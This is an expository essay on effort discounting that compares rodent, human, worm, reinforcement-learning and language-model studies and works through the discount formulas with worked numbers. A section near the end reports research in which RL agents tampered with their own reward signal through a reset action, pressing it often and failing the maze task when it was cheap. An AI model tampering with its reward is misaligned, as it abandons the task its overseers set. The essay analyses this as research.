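A deeper problem with the standard choice is that the high-effort option also gives more food, as Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020) explain in detail in *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors on Effort-Based vs Value-based Decision Making*. A treatment that moves an animal towards the low-effort option could therefore have changed its estimate of the work, its estimate of the food, or how it compares the two.

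The barrier controls don't solve this. Suppose that an ordinary rat values each pellet at 1 and subtracts 1.5 from the value of the food if it has to climb. One treatment raises that deduction to 2.5. Another leaves the deduction alone but halves the value of every pellet. The table uses these invented numbers and gives the value of the four-pellet arm first and the other arm second.

| Test | Ordinary rat | Climb costs 2.5 | Pellets worth half |
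|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier before the four pellets only | 2.5 against 2: climbs | 1.5 against 2: takes two pellets | 0.5 against 1: takes two pellets |
| No barrier | 4 against 2: takes four | 4 against 2: takes four | 2 against 1: takes four |
| Barrier in both arms | 2.5 against 0.5: takes four | 1.5 against −0.5: takes four | 0.5 against −0.5: takes four |
| Barrier before the four pellets, other arm empty | 2.5 against 0: climbs | 1.5 against 0: climbs | 0.5 against 0: climbs |

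The two treated rats make the same choice in every test, even though only one of them minds the climb more. The controls show that a rat still prefers more food to less, but not that it cares about the difference as much as before. An indifference point also can't show whether a rat minds the climb more or values the food less. The ordinary rat needs 3.5 pellets behind the barrier to match two in the open. It would need five if it minded the climb twice as much, and also five if it valued each pellet half as much.

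For dopamine, the experiments with chow and prefeeding provide some of the missing evidence. Bailey and colleagues took a more direct approach by building separate tasks for effort and reward and testing 16 mice on them.

In the effort task, both options delivered the same small drop of evaporated milk. A mouse could press one lever a set number of times or hold another lever down for 5 or 10 seconds. The required number of presses changed from day to day, between 1 and 160, and the mice moved from pressing to holding as it rose. The experimenters estimated each mouse's indifference point between pressing and holding, which was at a higher number of presses when the hold lasted 10 seconds than when it lasted 5.

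Both doses of haloperidol shifted the mice's choices towards holding, so they switched to it at a lower number of presses. The experimenters could calculate the switch point for 13 of the 16 mice. Since both options earned the same milk, a change in how much the mice liked milk is a poor explanation for the shift.

Time is still a possible explanation. Without the drug, the mice were not simply choosing the faster lever. Even when a mouse liked pressing and holding equally, the time they took differed by an average of about 11 seconds with the 5-second hold and 7 seconds with the 10-second hold. But haloperidol made the mice take longer to finish their presses without lengthening their holds, so pressing involved a longer wait as well as any extra effort it had come to require. The drug may also have made it harder to start each new press, which would make one long hold more attractive without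 changing the mouse's attitude to effort in general. Bailey and colleagues themselves distinguish between starting work and keeping it up.

In the reward task, mice pressed one lever five times for sugar water or another lever 10, 20, 40 or 80 times for a sugar pellet. The sugar water was a 5 or 20 per cent solution. When it was sweeter, 15 of the 16 mice switched away from the pellet at a lower number of presses. After half an hour of eating pellets freely, all 16 would press fewer times for another pellet. The task therefore detects changes in how much the mice value the food.

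Haloperidol again made the mice switch away from the pellet sooner. But the gap between their switch points for weak and strong sugar water was about the same with or without the drug. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the drug changed choices about effort but not choices about value.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. The pellet always took more presses than the sugar water, so the overall shift under haloperidol could have come from effort or from value. The unchanged gap is also hard to explain with a simple effort account. If every press had become more effortful, the extra sweetness should have been worth fewer presses, and the gap should have narrowed. Halving the value of all the food would have narrowed it too. With 16 mice, the experiment may have missed a modest narrowing, or the effort of pressing may not add up press by press. The result does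 show that mice on haloperidol still responded strongly to sweetness.

### Current practice in a study of chemotherapy

*Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats*, the 2026 study of doxorubicin, used several of these controls. Chemotherapy can damage nerves in the feet, which might make a rat avoid the barrier because it is unpleasant to touch. The experimenters laid a flat 10 cm strip with the barrier's texture in the other arm, so the rat walked on that texture whichever arm it chose.

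They also measured physical activity separately from choice. Rats on doxorubicin ran less on an exercise wheel than untreated rats on the day after the second, third and fourth weekly injections, but not six days after any injection. The maze tests took place on the sixth day, when illness was unlikely to be the reason a rat avoided the barrier. In the maze, both groups kept choosing the barrier arm on more than 80 per cent of trials, even after eight hours with access to the wheel.

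The experimenters seem to overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that doxorubicin does not impair decisions about effort. The alternative to climbing was a single piece of cereal, and three extra pieces are a large reward for one climb. By the arithmetic in the table, the cost of the climb would have to rise from 1.5 pieces to more than 3 before the rat switched. The rats were also on restricted food, and the experimenters acknowledge that hunger could have hidden a loss of willingness to work.

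The study had no test with a barrier in both arms, but none was needed to explain a drop in climbing because climbing didn't drop. The result that is hard to interpret, described earlier, is that treated rats kept climbing for longer as the reward shrank. A useful control would have been to shrink the reward with no barrier in the maze. If the treated rats had still been slower to leave the shrinking reward, the cause would have been habit or poor memory, not a greater willingness to climb.

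The lever task in the same study was meant to measure mental effort. Rats had to hold back from pressing for 5 seconds to earn one sugar pellet, or for 8 seconds to earn two, and a light came on when the time was up. During training, the experimenters followed the shorter wait with an 8-second gap and the longer wait with a 5-second gap, so a rat couldn't get to the next trial sooner by choosing the shorter wait. The two pellets still came at least 3 seconds later than the single pellet.

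The longer wait was riskier as well. Before treatment, the rats timed their presses correctly 75 per cent of the time on the 5-second lever and 63 per cent on the 8-second lever, so an average press earned about 0.75 pellets rather than one on the first and 1.25 rather than two on the second. When the experimenters raised the longer wait to 9 and then 10 seconds, the rats chose that lever less often, and untreated rats moved away from it more than treated ones. But accuracy on that lever also fell, so each press earned less food on average. The rats may have been avoiding the effort of holding back, the extra delay or the greater chance of getting nothing.

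## How does the value of a reward fall as effort rises?

An indifference point measures a reward's value to the rat at one barrier height. By finding indifference points at several heights, an experimenter can plot a curve of how that value falls as the climb gets higher. A discount function is a formula for such a curve. It gives a reward's subjective value from its size and the effort required, so it also predicts choices that nobody has tested yet.

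Bardgett and colleagues reduced the reward at only one barrier height, so their experiment gives a single point on a graph of reward value against effort, and several very different curves pass through that point.

### Four formulas

In each formula, A is the amount of reward in the high-effort option, E is the effort needed to get it, and V is what the option is worth to the chooser. A and V are in units of the reward, such as pellets. E can be in centimetres of barrier height, lever presses or any other measure of work.

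In the linear form, V = A − cE, each unit of effort E reduces the value V of a reward of size A by the same amount, c. For a rat climbing a barrier, the thirtieth centimetre reduces the reward's value as much as the fifth.

The hyperbolic form is V = A/(1 + kE), where k sets how steeply value falls. It divides the reward A by a factor that grows with effort E, so a climb that halves the value V of four pellets also halves the value of eight. Each extra centimetre of climb lowers the value by less than the one before. Researchers borrowed this form from work on delay, where it describes choices well.

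The parabolic form is V = A − kE², where k is a different constant, the value lost per squared unit of effort. A low barrier barely reduces the reward's value, but the reduction grows steeply as the barrier gets higher. Hartmann and colleagues proposed this form in 2013 in *Parabolic discounting of monetary rewards by physical effort*.

The sigmoidal form comes from Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*. With slightly different symbols from theirs, it is

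V = A × [1 − (S(E) − S(0)) × (1 + e^(−sp))], where S(E) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(E − p))).

S(E) rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S-shaped curve as effort increases. The turning point p is the effort at which it rises fastest, s sets how abrupt the rise is, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The other terms make V equal to A at zero effort and bring it towards zero at extreme effort. Value falls slowly at first, quickly around p, then slowly again.

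### Why one indifference point is not enough

In the SCH-23390 study, the average switch point for rats on saline was 4.7 pellets, midway between 5.2 and 4.2, so they valued 4.7 pellets behind a 30 cm barrier the same as two free ones. The linear form fits if c is (4.7 − 2)/30, or 0.09 pellets per centimetre. The hyperbolic form fits if 1 + 30k is 4.7/2, so k is 0.045.

Testing a second barrier height can't distinguish the linear form from the hyperbolic form if the free reward stays at two pellets. For a 15 cm barrier, the linear form puts indifference at 2 + 0.09 × 15 = 3.35 pellets, and the hyperbolic form puts it at 2 × (1 + 0.045 × 15), which is also 3.35. The two agree at every height because the hyperbolic formula rearranges to A = V + kVE, which is a straight line in E when V is fixed.

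Changing the free reward does distinguish the linear and hyperbolic forms. With four free pellets and the 30 cm barrier, the linear form adds the same 2.7 pellets as before and predicts indifference at 6.7. The hyperbolic form multiplies by the same 2.35 and predicts 9.4. Even the first offer of eight pellets would distinguish them, since a rat would climb for it under the linear form but not under the hyperbolic form.

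| Form | Constant that fits the first point | Indifference at 15 cm, two free pellets | Indifference at 30 cm, four free pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | c = 0.09 | 3.35 | 6.7 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 0.045 | 3.35 | 9.4 |
| Parabolic | k = 0.003 | 2.68 | 6.7 |
| Sigmoidal | one point can't fix both s and p | depends on s and p | 9.4 |

An experimenter who shrinks the costly reward, as Bardgett did, needs a second reward size to learn whether effort subtracts from value or scales it, and a second barrier height to learn whether the curve is parabolic. Adjusting the free reward is more efficient, because varying the barrier height alone can distinguish the linear form from the hyperbolic. With 4.7 pellets fixed behind a 15 cm barrier, the linear form predicts indifference at 3.35 free pellets and the hyperbolic form predicts it at 2.8.

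The calculation also assumes that a rat values the eighth pellet as much as the first. If each extra pellet adds less value than the last, a climb that subtracts a fixed amount of value will take more pellets to offset when the free arm holds four than when it holds fewer. Effort would then appear to divide the reward's value even though it subtracts from it.

### Mental effort in people

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, ran a version with two reward sizes. They used the letter-memory task described earlier, the N-back, where N is how many places back a person has to remember. In the first experiment, 25 younger and 25 older adults practised each level, then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less.

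The experimenters titrated the offer for the easy task, starting at $1 and making each adjustment half the size of the last. Someone who values $2 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back takes the 1-back at $1.00, then picks the 4-back when the 1-back pays $0.50, $0.75, $0.88, $0.94 and $0.97, and ends at $0.98. Six choices thus locate the indifference point to within a couple of cents. However, the later adjustments are too small to correct a mistake on the first choice. If a person whose true value is $0.40 mistakenly takes the 4-back at the start, the estimate can't fall below $1.02.

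On average, younger adults valued $2 for doing the 4-back the same as $0.98 for doing the 1-back, while for older adults the equivalent was $0.40. People also made more errors at higher levels, but even after controlling for accuracy and speed, Westbrook and colleagues found that value fell as the level rose. The age difference is less certain, because a later meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, found no significant overall effect of age on effort preferences. It did find signs of an effect specific to mental effort, but from only a few studies.

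Value fell in roughly a straight line as N increased. This doesn't establish the linear form, because the apparent shape of a discount function depends on the unit of effort, and each step in N may not add the same amount of effort. The younger adults rated their effort at 6.7 out of 21 for the 1-back and 15.5 for the 4-back, and their ratings then stayed almost flat up to the 6-back. If the same choices were plotted against those ratings, the curve would drop sharply at the end.

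The second experiment, with 33 new participants, offered either $1 or $5 for the harder levels. On average, $1 for the 3-back was worth $0.60, a loss of $0.40. At that rate, $5 for the 3-back should have been worth $4.60 if effort subtracted a fixed sum, or $3.00 if it reduced the reward by a fixed proportion. It was actually worth $3.07. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that discounting was "clearly not subtractive", though they thought their data were far too limited to pick a particular function.

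### Physical effort in people

Grip force is a better unit because an experimenter can set it as a share of each person's maximum. In the first experiment by Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 23 people chose between two sums of money that required different levels of grip force. They had to carry out about 30 per cent of their choices. Every grip lasted 12 seconds, so options that took more effort did not also involve a longer wait. On another day, the same people chose between sums that would arrive after delays of up to 75 weeks.

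The hyperbolic form fit choices about delay best, but the sigmoidal form was clearly better for effort. It correctly predicted 84 per cent of effort choices, against 77 per cent for the hyperbolic. The estimates averaged about 10.5 for s and 0.70 for p, with effort on a scale where 1 is the person's maximum. For someone with these averages, a reward keeps 99 per cent of its value when it requires a grip at a quarter of maximum, 89 per cent at half and 37 per cent at three-quarters. Participants varied a good deal around this pattern.

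The parabolic form also fit much better than the hyperbolic, and a more flexible power function fit almost as well as the sigmoidal. This is solid evidence that a reward loses little value when the effort is light and disproportionately more as the effort becomes heavy. It is less certain whether the curve flattens again at the highest effort levels, because Klein-Flügge and colleagues designed the choices to detect the initial bend.

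A second experiment measured indifference points without assuming any formula. Fourteen people chose between a fixed sum for no effort, either 40 pence or £2, and a variable sum for squeezing at one of six grip strengths between 15 and 100 per cent of their maximum. For ten of them, the reward's value again fell slowly at first and then steeply as effort rose. Effort reduced the reward's value by a smaller proportion when the stakes were higher.

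A formula that only scales the reward can't produce that last result, because it removes the same share from any amount. Westbrook's data show a slight difference in the same direction, with the $5 offer keeping 61 per cent of its value and the $1 offer 60. A purely subtractive formula predicts a much larger difference than that. Human effort discounting seems to lie between the two formulas, and Klein-Flügge and colleagues leave the question open.

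A person may discount rewards at different rates for mental and physical effort. In *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (2017), Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski found only weak to moderate correlations between people's discounting parameters for the two.

### Do worms discount effort?

In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues tested the scaling idea on a nematode worm about a millimetre long. The worm eats bacteria by contracting, or pumping, its pharynx, a muscular tube. The experimenters grew bacteria with cephalexin, an antibiotic that stops the cells from dividing properly, so they became long filaments. Worms pumped at about the same rate on long bacteria as on normal ones, but those raised on long bacteria stored less fat. Each pump evidently delivered less food, so a worm had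 to pump more for the same meal.

The long bacteria contained as much protein, carbohydrate and fat as normal ones. To check whether one food smelled more attractive, the experimenters put both in a small T-maze with a chemical that paralysed worms on arrival, and the worms showed no significant preference. However, the published t statistic of 1.65 corresponds to a p-value of about .10, not the .36 printed beside it, so a slight difference in attraction remains possible.

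Without the paralysing chemical, worms could sample both patches for an hour. At equal densities they slightly preferred normal bacteria, scoring 0.10 on an index where zero means indifference. The worms preferred long bacteria when these were twice as dense as the normal ones (−0.17), and were close to indifferent when they were 1.5 times as dense (0.03). This near-indifference at 1.5 times the density implies that elongation cut the food's value to about two-thirds.

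Millet and colleagues then predicted new indifference points. If elongation always leaves two-thirds of the value, worms should be indifferent between normal food at density 2 and long food at 3, and between normal food at 0.5 and long food at 0.75. The worms showed no detectable preference in either test. If elongation instead subtracted a fixed 0.5, the long food would have needed densities of 2.5 and 1.0 to match the normal food. Each test used at least 120 plates, which was probably enough to detect a preference as large as the one at equal densities.

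This is the two-reward-size test from the pellet example, and the worms behaved as the scaling forms predict. But the experimenters never varied how hard the bacteria were to eat, so the result can't distinguish the hyperbolic form from the sigmoidal. At a single level of effort, any form that scales the reward predicts the same ratio.

### A choice without a comparison

The worm study explains how the preference arises. The experimenters filmed single worms for 15 minutes in an arena with one patch of food. Worms entered patches of long and normal bacteria at the same rate, but they left the patches of long bacteria more often.

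That is enough to produce a preference in the maze. Suppose worms find both patches equally often, but stay ten minutes per visit on normal food and eight on long bacteria. After a while, about 56 per cent of the feeding worms will be on normal food. If the experimenter makes the long bacteria denser, worms stay on them longer, and at some density the worms divide equally between the patches. That density gives an indifference point, although each worm has only responded to the food in front of it and has not compared the two arms.

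An animal can therefore make choices that look like discounting without deliberating. Bardgett's rat must have learned something about both arms, because it turns at the junction before it climbs, whereas the worm expends effort as it eats and moves on sooner if the food is poor.

One of the paper's reviewers thought this made the economic language unnecessary, since worms might simply estimate their rate of reward and leave when it falls below a threshold. The reviewer also objected that the indifference points described a group rather than an individual. Millet and colleagues replied that other accepted effort tasks also involve staying or leaving. In the progressive-ratio task, a rat can stop pressing the lever and eat freely available food instead. In one human task, people decide whether to squeeze a handgrip to collect apples from a virtual tree.

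The comparison with the rat is fair, but the apple task is less similar because people see how much effort is required before they commit. The reviewer's alternative also shares a problem with lever pressing, which is that effort and time rise together. A worm that pumps at the same rate but gets less food per pump also gets less food per minute, so its preference could reflect the slower intake as much as the extra effort.

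The dopamine results were harder to reconcile with those from rodents. Mutant worms without the receptor DOP-3, a relative of the mammalian D2 receptor, showed no preference between the two foods at equal density. They appeared more tolerant of the difficult food, whereas blocking D2 receptors makes rats less willing to work. Mutants with reduced dopamine production, faulty dopamine reuptake, or no DOP-1 or DOP-2 receptors behaved like ordinary worms. Millet and colleagues call part of this puzzling and note that the mutations were lifelong, while most rodent experiments use short-acting drugs.

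Another reviewer pointed out that losing DOP-3 also affects movement and perhaps feeding. A worm that wandered regardless of food would also look indifferent. Offering the mutants long bacteria at double density would help to distinguish the two explanations, because worms that tolerated the extra effort should prefer the denser patch.

### Can effort add value?

All four formulas assume that more effort never makes a reward more attractive. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) tested this assumption in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*. Their 91 participants chose between a custom-made mug worth 15 Polish zlotys, which came with a climb of 45 to 270 steps, and an adjustable sum of money for no effort. Some were told they would have to climb the stairs for the mug. Others were told they already owned the mug because they had climbed the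 stairs, and could keep or sell it.

For some participants, the effort and the reward were both imaginary. In the "real" condition, people first did 270 steps on a stepping machine, saw the actual mug, and knew they would receive the outcome of one of their choices.

More steps made people less likely to choose the mug when the climb was still ahead, in both the real and imaginary conditions. In the real condition, more steps made people more likely to keep the mug if they had already done the climb. The estimated slope for this past effort was 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19), so the evidence for a positive effect is weak. The evidence that this slope differed from the slope for future effort, −0.20, was much stronger.

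Marcowski and colleagues suggest that people justify past exertion by valuing what it earned them. They also acknowledge a weakness in the "real" condition. Everyone had climbed the same 270 steps before making any choices, so the differences between 45 and 270 steps existed only in the instructions.

Effort already spent can't deter anyone, so its positive effect doesn't contradict effort discounting, which concerns work still needed to obtain a reward. The results for individual people are harder to reconcile with effort discounting. Marcowski and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a formula that, in different letters from theirs, is V = A × [1 + waE^g − (1 − w)bE^h]. The parameters a and b set the strength of effort's positive and negative effects, g and h set how each grows with effort, and w is the weight on the positive side. Even when the climb was still ahead, value rose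 steadily with effort in 8 per cent of the fitted curves and fell steadily in only 41 per cent, while the rest changed direction at least once.

Those percentages probably overstate how strange people's preferences are, because a formula with five adjustable constants can fit a few inconsistent choices at five levels of effort. The formula did predict choices left out of the fitting better than its rivals, getting 73 per cent right for future effort compared with 67 per cent for the next best, but it was the best model in only about a third of cases.

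A person may also choose the harder task because it isn't much harder for them. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred an easy task, but some took the difficult one, especially when the reward went up. The amount that the difficult task slowed a person down predicted how their choices changed with the reward.

Many discounting procedures can't distinguish someone who enjoys effort from someone who doesn't mind it. Westbrook and colleagues, for example, never offered the harder task for less money than the easier 1-back, though they point out that someone bored by the 1-back might have accepted. They suggest starting with equal pay for both tasks and using the person's first choice to decide which offer to adjust.

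### Rats that work more for smaller rewards

A discount function also treats a given amount of reward, A, as always worth the same. *When is it Worth Working?* describes an experiment that shows what happens when an animal's need changes. Thirsty rats lived in cages where the only water came from a computer task. A rat sorted an image into one of two classes and received a drop of water if it was right, which happened about 80 per cent of the time. Every few weeks the experimenters changed the size of the drop.

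Researchers call this arrangement a closed economy because the animal gets everything it consumes by working. *The Risky Closed Economy* explains that in an open economy, the experimenter supplies extra food outside the session, so the animal's daily intake doesn't depend on its work.

The rats did more trials when the drops of water were small and very few when the drops were large. But they drank up to three times as much in total when water was easy to earn, so the work was still deterring them. Someone who measured motivation by counting trials would miss this and conclude that small rewards motivate rats more.

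Both results can hold because rats will drink more than they need. *Training Rats Using Water Rewards Without Water Restriction* puts a rat's daily need at 12 to 13 millilitres and the amount that satisfies it at 20 to 24. A rat that earned an average of 16 microlitres per trial and stopped at 12 millilitres would do 750 trials. If the drops doubled in size and the rat drank 20 millilitres, it would do only 625.

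In the same study, rats worked for plain water even when they could meet their needs without it. When they had unlimited water with a sour additive, which they would drink only as needed, they did 766 trials a day for plain water, compared with 936 when they had no other source.

The neuroscientist explains the rats' choices with a model that has two adjustable constants, one for the amount of water that satisfies the rat and one for its aversion to work. The next drop is worth less as the rat approaches satiety, and the rat stops when that drop is no longer worth another trial. A rat given small drops stays thirsty for longer, so it keeps working even though each trial yields less water. The model can explain this without a change in the rat's aversion to work.

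## What can serve as effort for an artificial agent?

Rats already dislike climbing, and the barrier task measures how much. A computer program has no muscles to tire, so testing one for effort discounting requires something it has a reason to avoid. Reinforcement learning agents are the simplest case. They learn by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward, and whoever defines the reward can subtract a penalty from it. Language models are a harder case, because developers disclose only part of what they reward and penalise in training.

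### Helping across a desert

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) discuss effort discounting, cite Bardgett's work with rats and build a related test for reinforcement learning agents. They wanted to know whether an agent helps another because it values the other's welfare. They reasoned that an agent with this motive should keep helping as the cost of helping rises, so they measured cost sensitivity, which is how strongly an agent's choices change when the cost of an option changes.

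Two agents live in a grid world with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from a shrub. An act of help occurs when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picks and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

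The effort is crossing a strip of desert between the red and yellow fruit. The wider the desert, the longer the tall agent goes without eating when it crosses to help. Mao and colleagues trained the agents on deserts of 0 to 15 cells and tested them on deserts of up to 20.

The tall agent also had a reason to help. At each step, its reward fell by β times the amount by which its recent takings exceeded the short agent's. β was 0.75 for Agent A, 0.5 for Agent B and 0.25 for Agent C. As the desert widened, A kept helping more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

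This experiment keeps the barrier step from the rat experiments, using a wider desert instead of a higher wall. It omits the devaluation step and the choice between two rewards of known size. Mao and colleagues counted acts of help but did not calculate an indifference point, so their results show that a crossing deterred A less than B, but not how much fruit a crossing was worth to either.

The result is also less informative than it looks, because β penalizes inequality. Even Agent C loses a fruit's worth of reward by staying one fruit ahead for about four steps. Its failure to help may therefore reflect poor learning as much as low regard for its partner. With only one tall agent at each value of β, luck in training could also explain some of the differences.

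Mao and colleagues are cautious about the moral interpretation. An agent that crosses any desert for any purpose would score well on their test, much like a perseverating rat that keeps climbing for a shrinking reward. They say the test also needs a morally neutral task, in which a good agent should respond as the required effort rises, but they had not run one. They doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

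### When delay looks like effort

The tall agent loses only time by crossing the desert. But most reinforcement learning agents discount delayed rewards, multiplying a reward that is n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Discounting for delay can by itself produce behavior that looks convincingly like effort discounting.

Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and no effort cost of any kind. It can have a reward of 2, or a reward of 8 that takes n more steps to reach. It is indifferent when

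8 × 0.95ⁿ = 2, so n = ln 4 / −ln 0.95 ≈ 27.

At 27 extra steps the larger reward is worth 2.003, and at 28 it is worth 1.90. An experimenter who gradually lengthened the path would see the agent switch to the smaller reward, and might wrongly report that 27 steps of work offset six units of reward. Shrinking the larger reward instead would mislead in the same way. With the path fixed at 10 extra steps, the agent needs 3.34 units at the far end to match two units nearby, as if the effort of walking subtracted 1.34 units.

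The remedy, as with rats, is to make the agent wait equally long for the smaller reward. The agent then takes the 8 at any distance. Now suppose that a second agent, with the same discount factor, also loses 0.1 units of reward for each step it walks but nothing for a step it spends waiting. Its walking costs add up to 2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), so with equal waits it is indifferent when

8 × 0.95ⁿ − 2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) = 2 × 0.95ⁿ.

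This also reduces to 8 × 0.95ⁿ = 2, so the answer is again 27 steps. Without the equal waits, the second agent would have switched at about 18. An indifference point of 27 steps can therefore come from an agent that minds only delay or from one that also minds walking, depending on the test.

The number of extra steps an agent will take also depends heavily on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent without effort costs would take 138 extra steps before the reward of 8 lost its advantage.

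### A model with an explicit effort cost

Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, did the reverse and modelled effort without delay. They start from a simple formula for the value of trying:

U = r × effort / (difficulty + effort) − c × effort.

r is the reward for success, the fraction is the chance of success, and c is the amount each unit of effort subtracts from the value. The value is highest when effort equals √(difficulty × r/c) − difficulty.

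With c at 0.2 and a reward of 1, the best effort peaks at 1.25 when difficulty is 1.25, then falls to zero when difficulty reaches 5. Doubling the reward makes effort worthwhile up to a difficulty of 10. An agent may make little effort because a task is easy or because it is too hard to be worth attempting, so effort is a poor guide to how hard the agent finds the task.

Their fuller model, based on a circuit in the brain, reduces effort to a choice between "boosting" and not boosting. A boost makes the correct response stand out more clearly from its rivals. After each trial the model updates its estimate Q of what the chosen option is worth:

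new Q = old Q + α × (R − c·x − old Q).

R is the reward received, x is 1 after a boost and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. The designer can therefore set the effort cost explicitly, whereas researchers have to infer a rat's effort cost from its behaviour.

Verguts and colleagues used this model to simulate the barrier T-maze. They represented the barrier as a strong competing tendency to stay put, trained the model on each arm separately, then let it choose. To imitate dopamine depletion, they removed the option of boosting. Without a barrier, the intact and depleted models both preferred the larger reward. With a barrier, the intact model still preferred the larger reward, but the depleted model chose the smaller one, as Salamone's rats had in 1994.

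Verguts and colleagues do not report indifference points, but we can estimate them from the published settings. If a boost multiplies the strength of each response by ten, the model gets past the barrier 88 per cent of the time with a boost and 46 per cent without. Suppose the low-effort option gives a reward of 1, the high-effort option gives a reward of R, and 0.2 is subtracted for a boost. An intact model that boosts whenever doing so raises its expected net reward is indifferent when 0.88R − 0.2 = 1, so R is about 1.4. The depleted model, which does not boost, is indifferent when 0.46R = 1, so R is about 2.2.

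The effort cost c doesn't appear in the second equation. In this model, losing dopamine makes the climb likely to fail without raising its effort cost. The model's choices match those of rats, but this mechanism fits rats less well than that match suggests. When the other arm was empty, Cousins's depleted rats chose the barrier arm and climbed. The depleted model would also choose that arm, but would fail on more than half its attempts.

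### Putting a price on tampering

A designer who sets the costs can work out what an agent should choose, then check whether it does. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that could tamper with their own reward signal.

The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 unit of reward, with less for slower runs. Metoyer also gave the agents three artificial needs: seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew slowly. The agents' "drive" was the sum of the squares of these needs, so it started at 0.75, and every fall in drive earned an equal amount of reward. An agent could gain at most 0.75 this way in an episode, because it could not reduce its drive by more than the starting amount.

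Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero at once, with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each use. The first use gives an immediate reward of 0.75, which exceeds every penalty except 1. But an agent that fetches the key and opens the door relieves much of the same drive without the action. In a smaller, simplified version of the maze, Metoyer calculated that the action added only about 0.012 to the best achievable return. The best policy there reaches the goal whatever the penalty. It uses the action once at the start if the penalty is below 0.0114, and otherwise never uses it.

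| Price per press | Best policy in the simplified maze | Training runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | press once, then solve | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | press once, then solve | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | solve without pressing | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | solve without pressing | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

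The agents' behaviour changed somewhere between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes the calculated threshold. This agrees only loosely with the calculation, since Metoyer tested no penalty in between and the threshold in the full maze may be higher. More importantly, at a penalty of 0.01, below the threshold, the agents pressed about 27 times an episode when they should have pressed once, and they usually failed the task.

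The reward favors the task over tampering, but someone inferring preferences from these choices would say that the agents valued tampering more until its cost became too high. When tampering had no cost, the agents earned about 0.69 per episode after discounting, while the best successful routes earned at least 1.48. Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm, a standard one called PPO, failed to learn the task. At zero cost, the agents' choices remained close to random, and they pressed less often than a random agent, which would press on one step in seven.

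Much of this behaviour was choice noise, meaning variation that doesn't come from the values of the options. A sharp change in behaviour at a certain price is therefore not enough to establish an indifference point, even for an agent whose reward we know exactly. (Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep tampering at a price of 0.1, and reports that the prediction failed.)

### What could a language model be avoiding?

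Researchers can't usually calculate the right answer for a language model, so they have to be clear about what the supposed cost is. A stated cost, such as coins, points or a description of pain, exists only in the text or rules given to the model. An incurred cost is a resource the model uses, such as steps, computation or tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes). Task difficulty is a cost only if the model uses more resources or fails more often on harder tasks.

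| | Who bears it? | Can an experimenter grade it? | Does anything in training make the model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cost | A person or character in the text, or nobody | Yes, by changing a number | Perhaps indirectly, through how people write about such costs |
| Incurred cost | Mostly whoever pays for the computation and waits for the answer | Yes, though less precisely | Sometimes, when developers penalise length |
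| Task difficulty | Depends on the extra work and the risk of failure | Only through ratings, success rates or completion times | Perhaps, if failure earned less reward |

In effort discounting, the agent that makes the choice must also bear the cost. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), six language models judged whether sums between €0.10 and €1,000 made up for the user's waiting or pain. Their choices may show how a model weighs somebody else's inconvenience, which is worth knowing for a digital assistant, but they don't measure effort discounting.

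A stated cost is easy to vary in steps, but its effect can depend on the surrounding text. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that all seven language models tested were patient in choices between sooner and later rewards. Adding a sentence about pressure raised their discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it came as a follow-up in the same conversation, although the wait described to the models hadn't changed.

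Tokens are a better analogue of a rat's labour, since a model has to produce them. They also track difficulty to some extent. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two open models used more tokens on the items that took people longer to answer. When averaged by task type, token counts and human response times had a correlation of about 0.89, though there were only a handful of task types. But token count isn't the only measure of effort, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports token count and effort separately. Token counts also show only how much work a model did, not whether it would give up anything to avoid that work.

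### Who pays for reasoning effort?

Many language models now have a setting that their providers call reasoning effort, usually with levels from "low" to "max". This differs from the rat's climb because the user normally picks the level and pays for it.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting of eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of computer tasks. To measure the cost of unneeded effort, they considered only tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model made 28 calls per task instead of 15 and reread a longer history each time.

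The models evidently didn't stop as soon as an easy task was done. Sun and colleagues describe the setting as close to a fixed multiplier on computation. By contrast, the token counts of the two models in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* barely changed between low, medium and high. This may be because they are different models and were given short reasoning problems, which leave less room to keep checking than computer tasks that can go on for dozens of calls.

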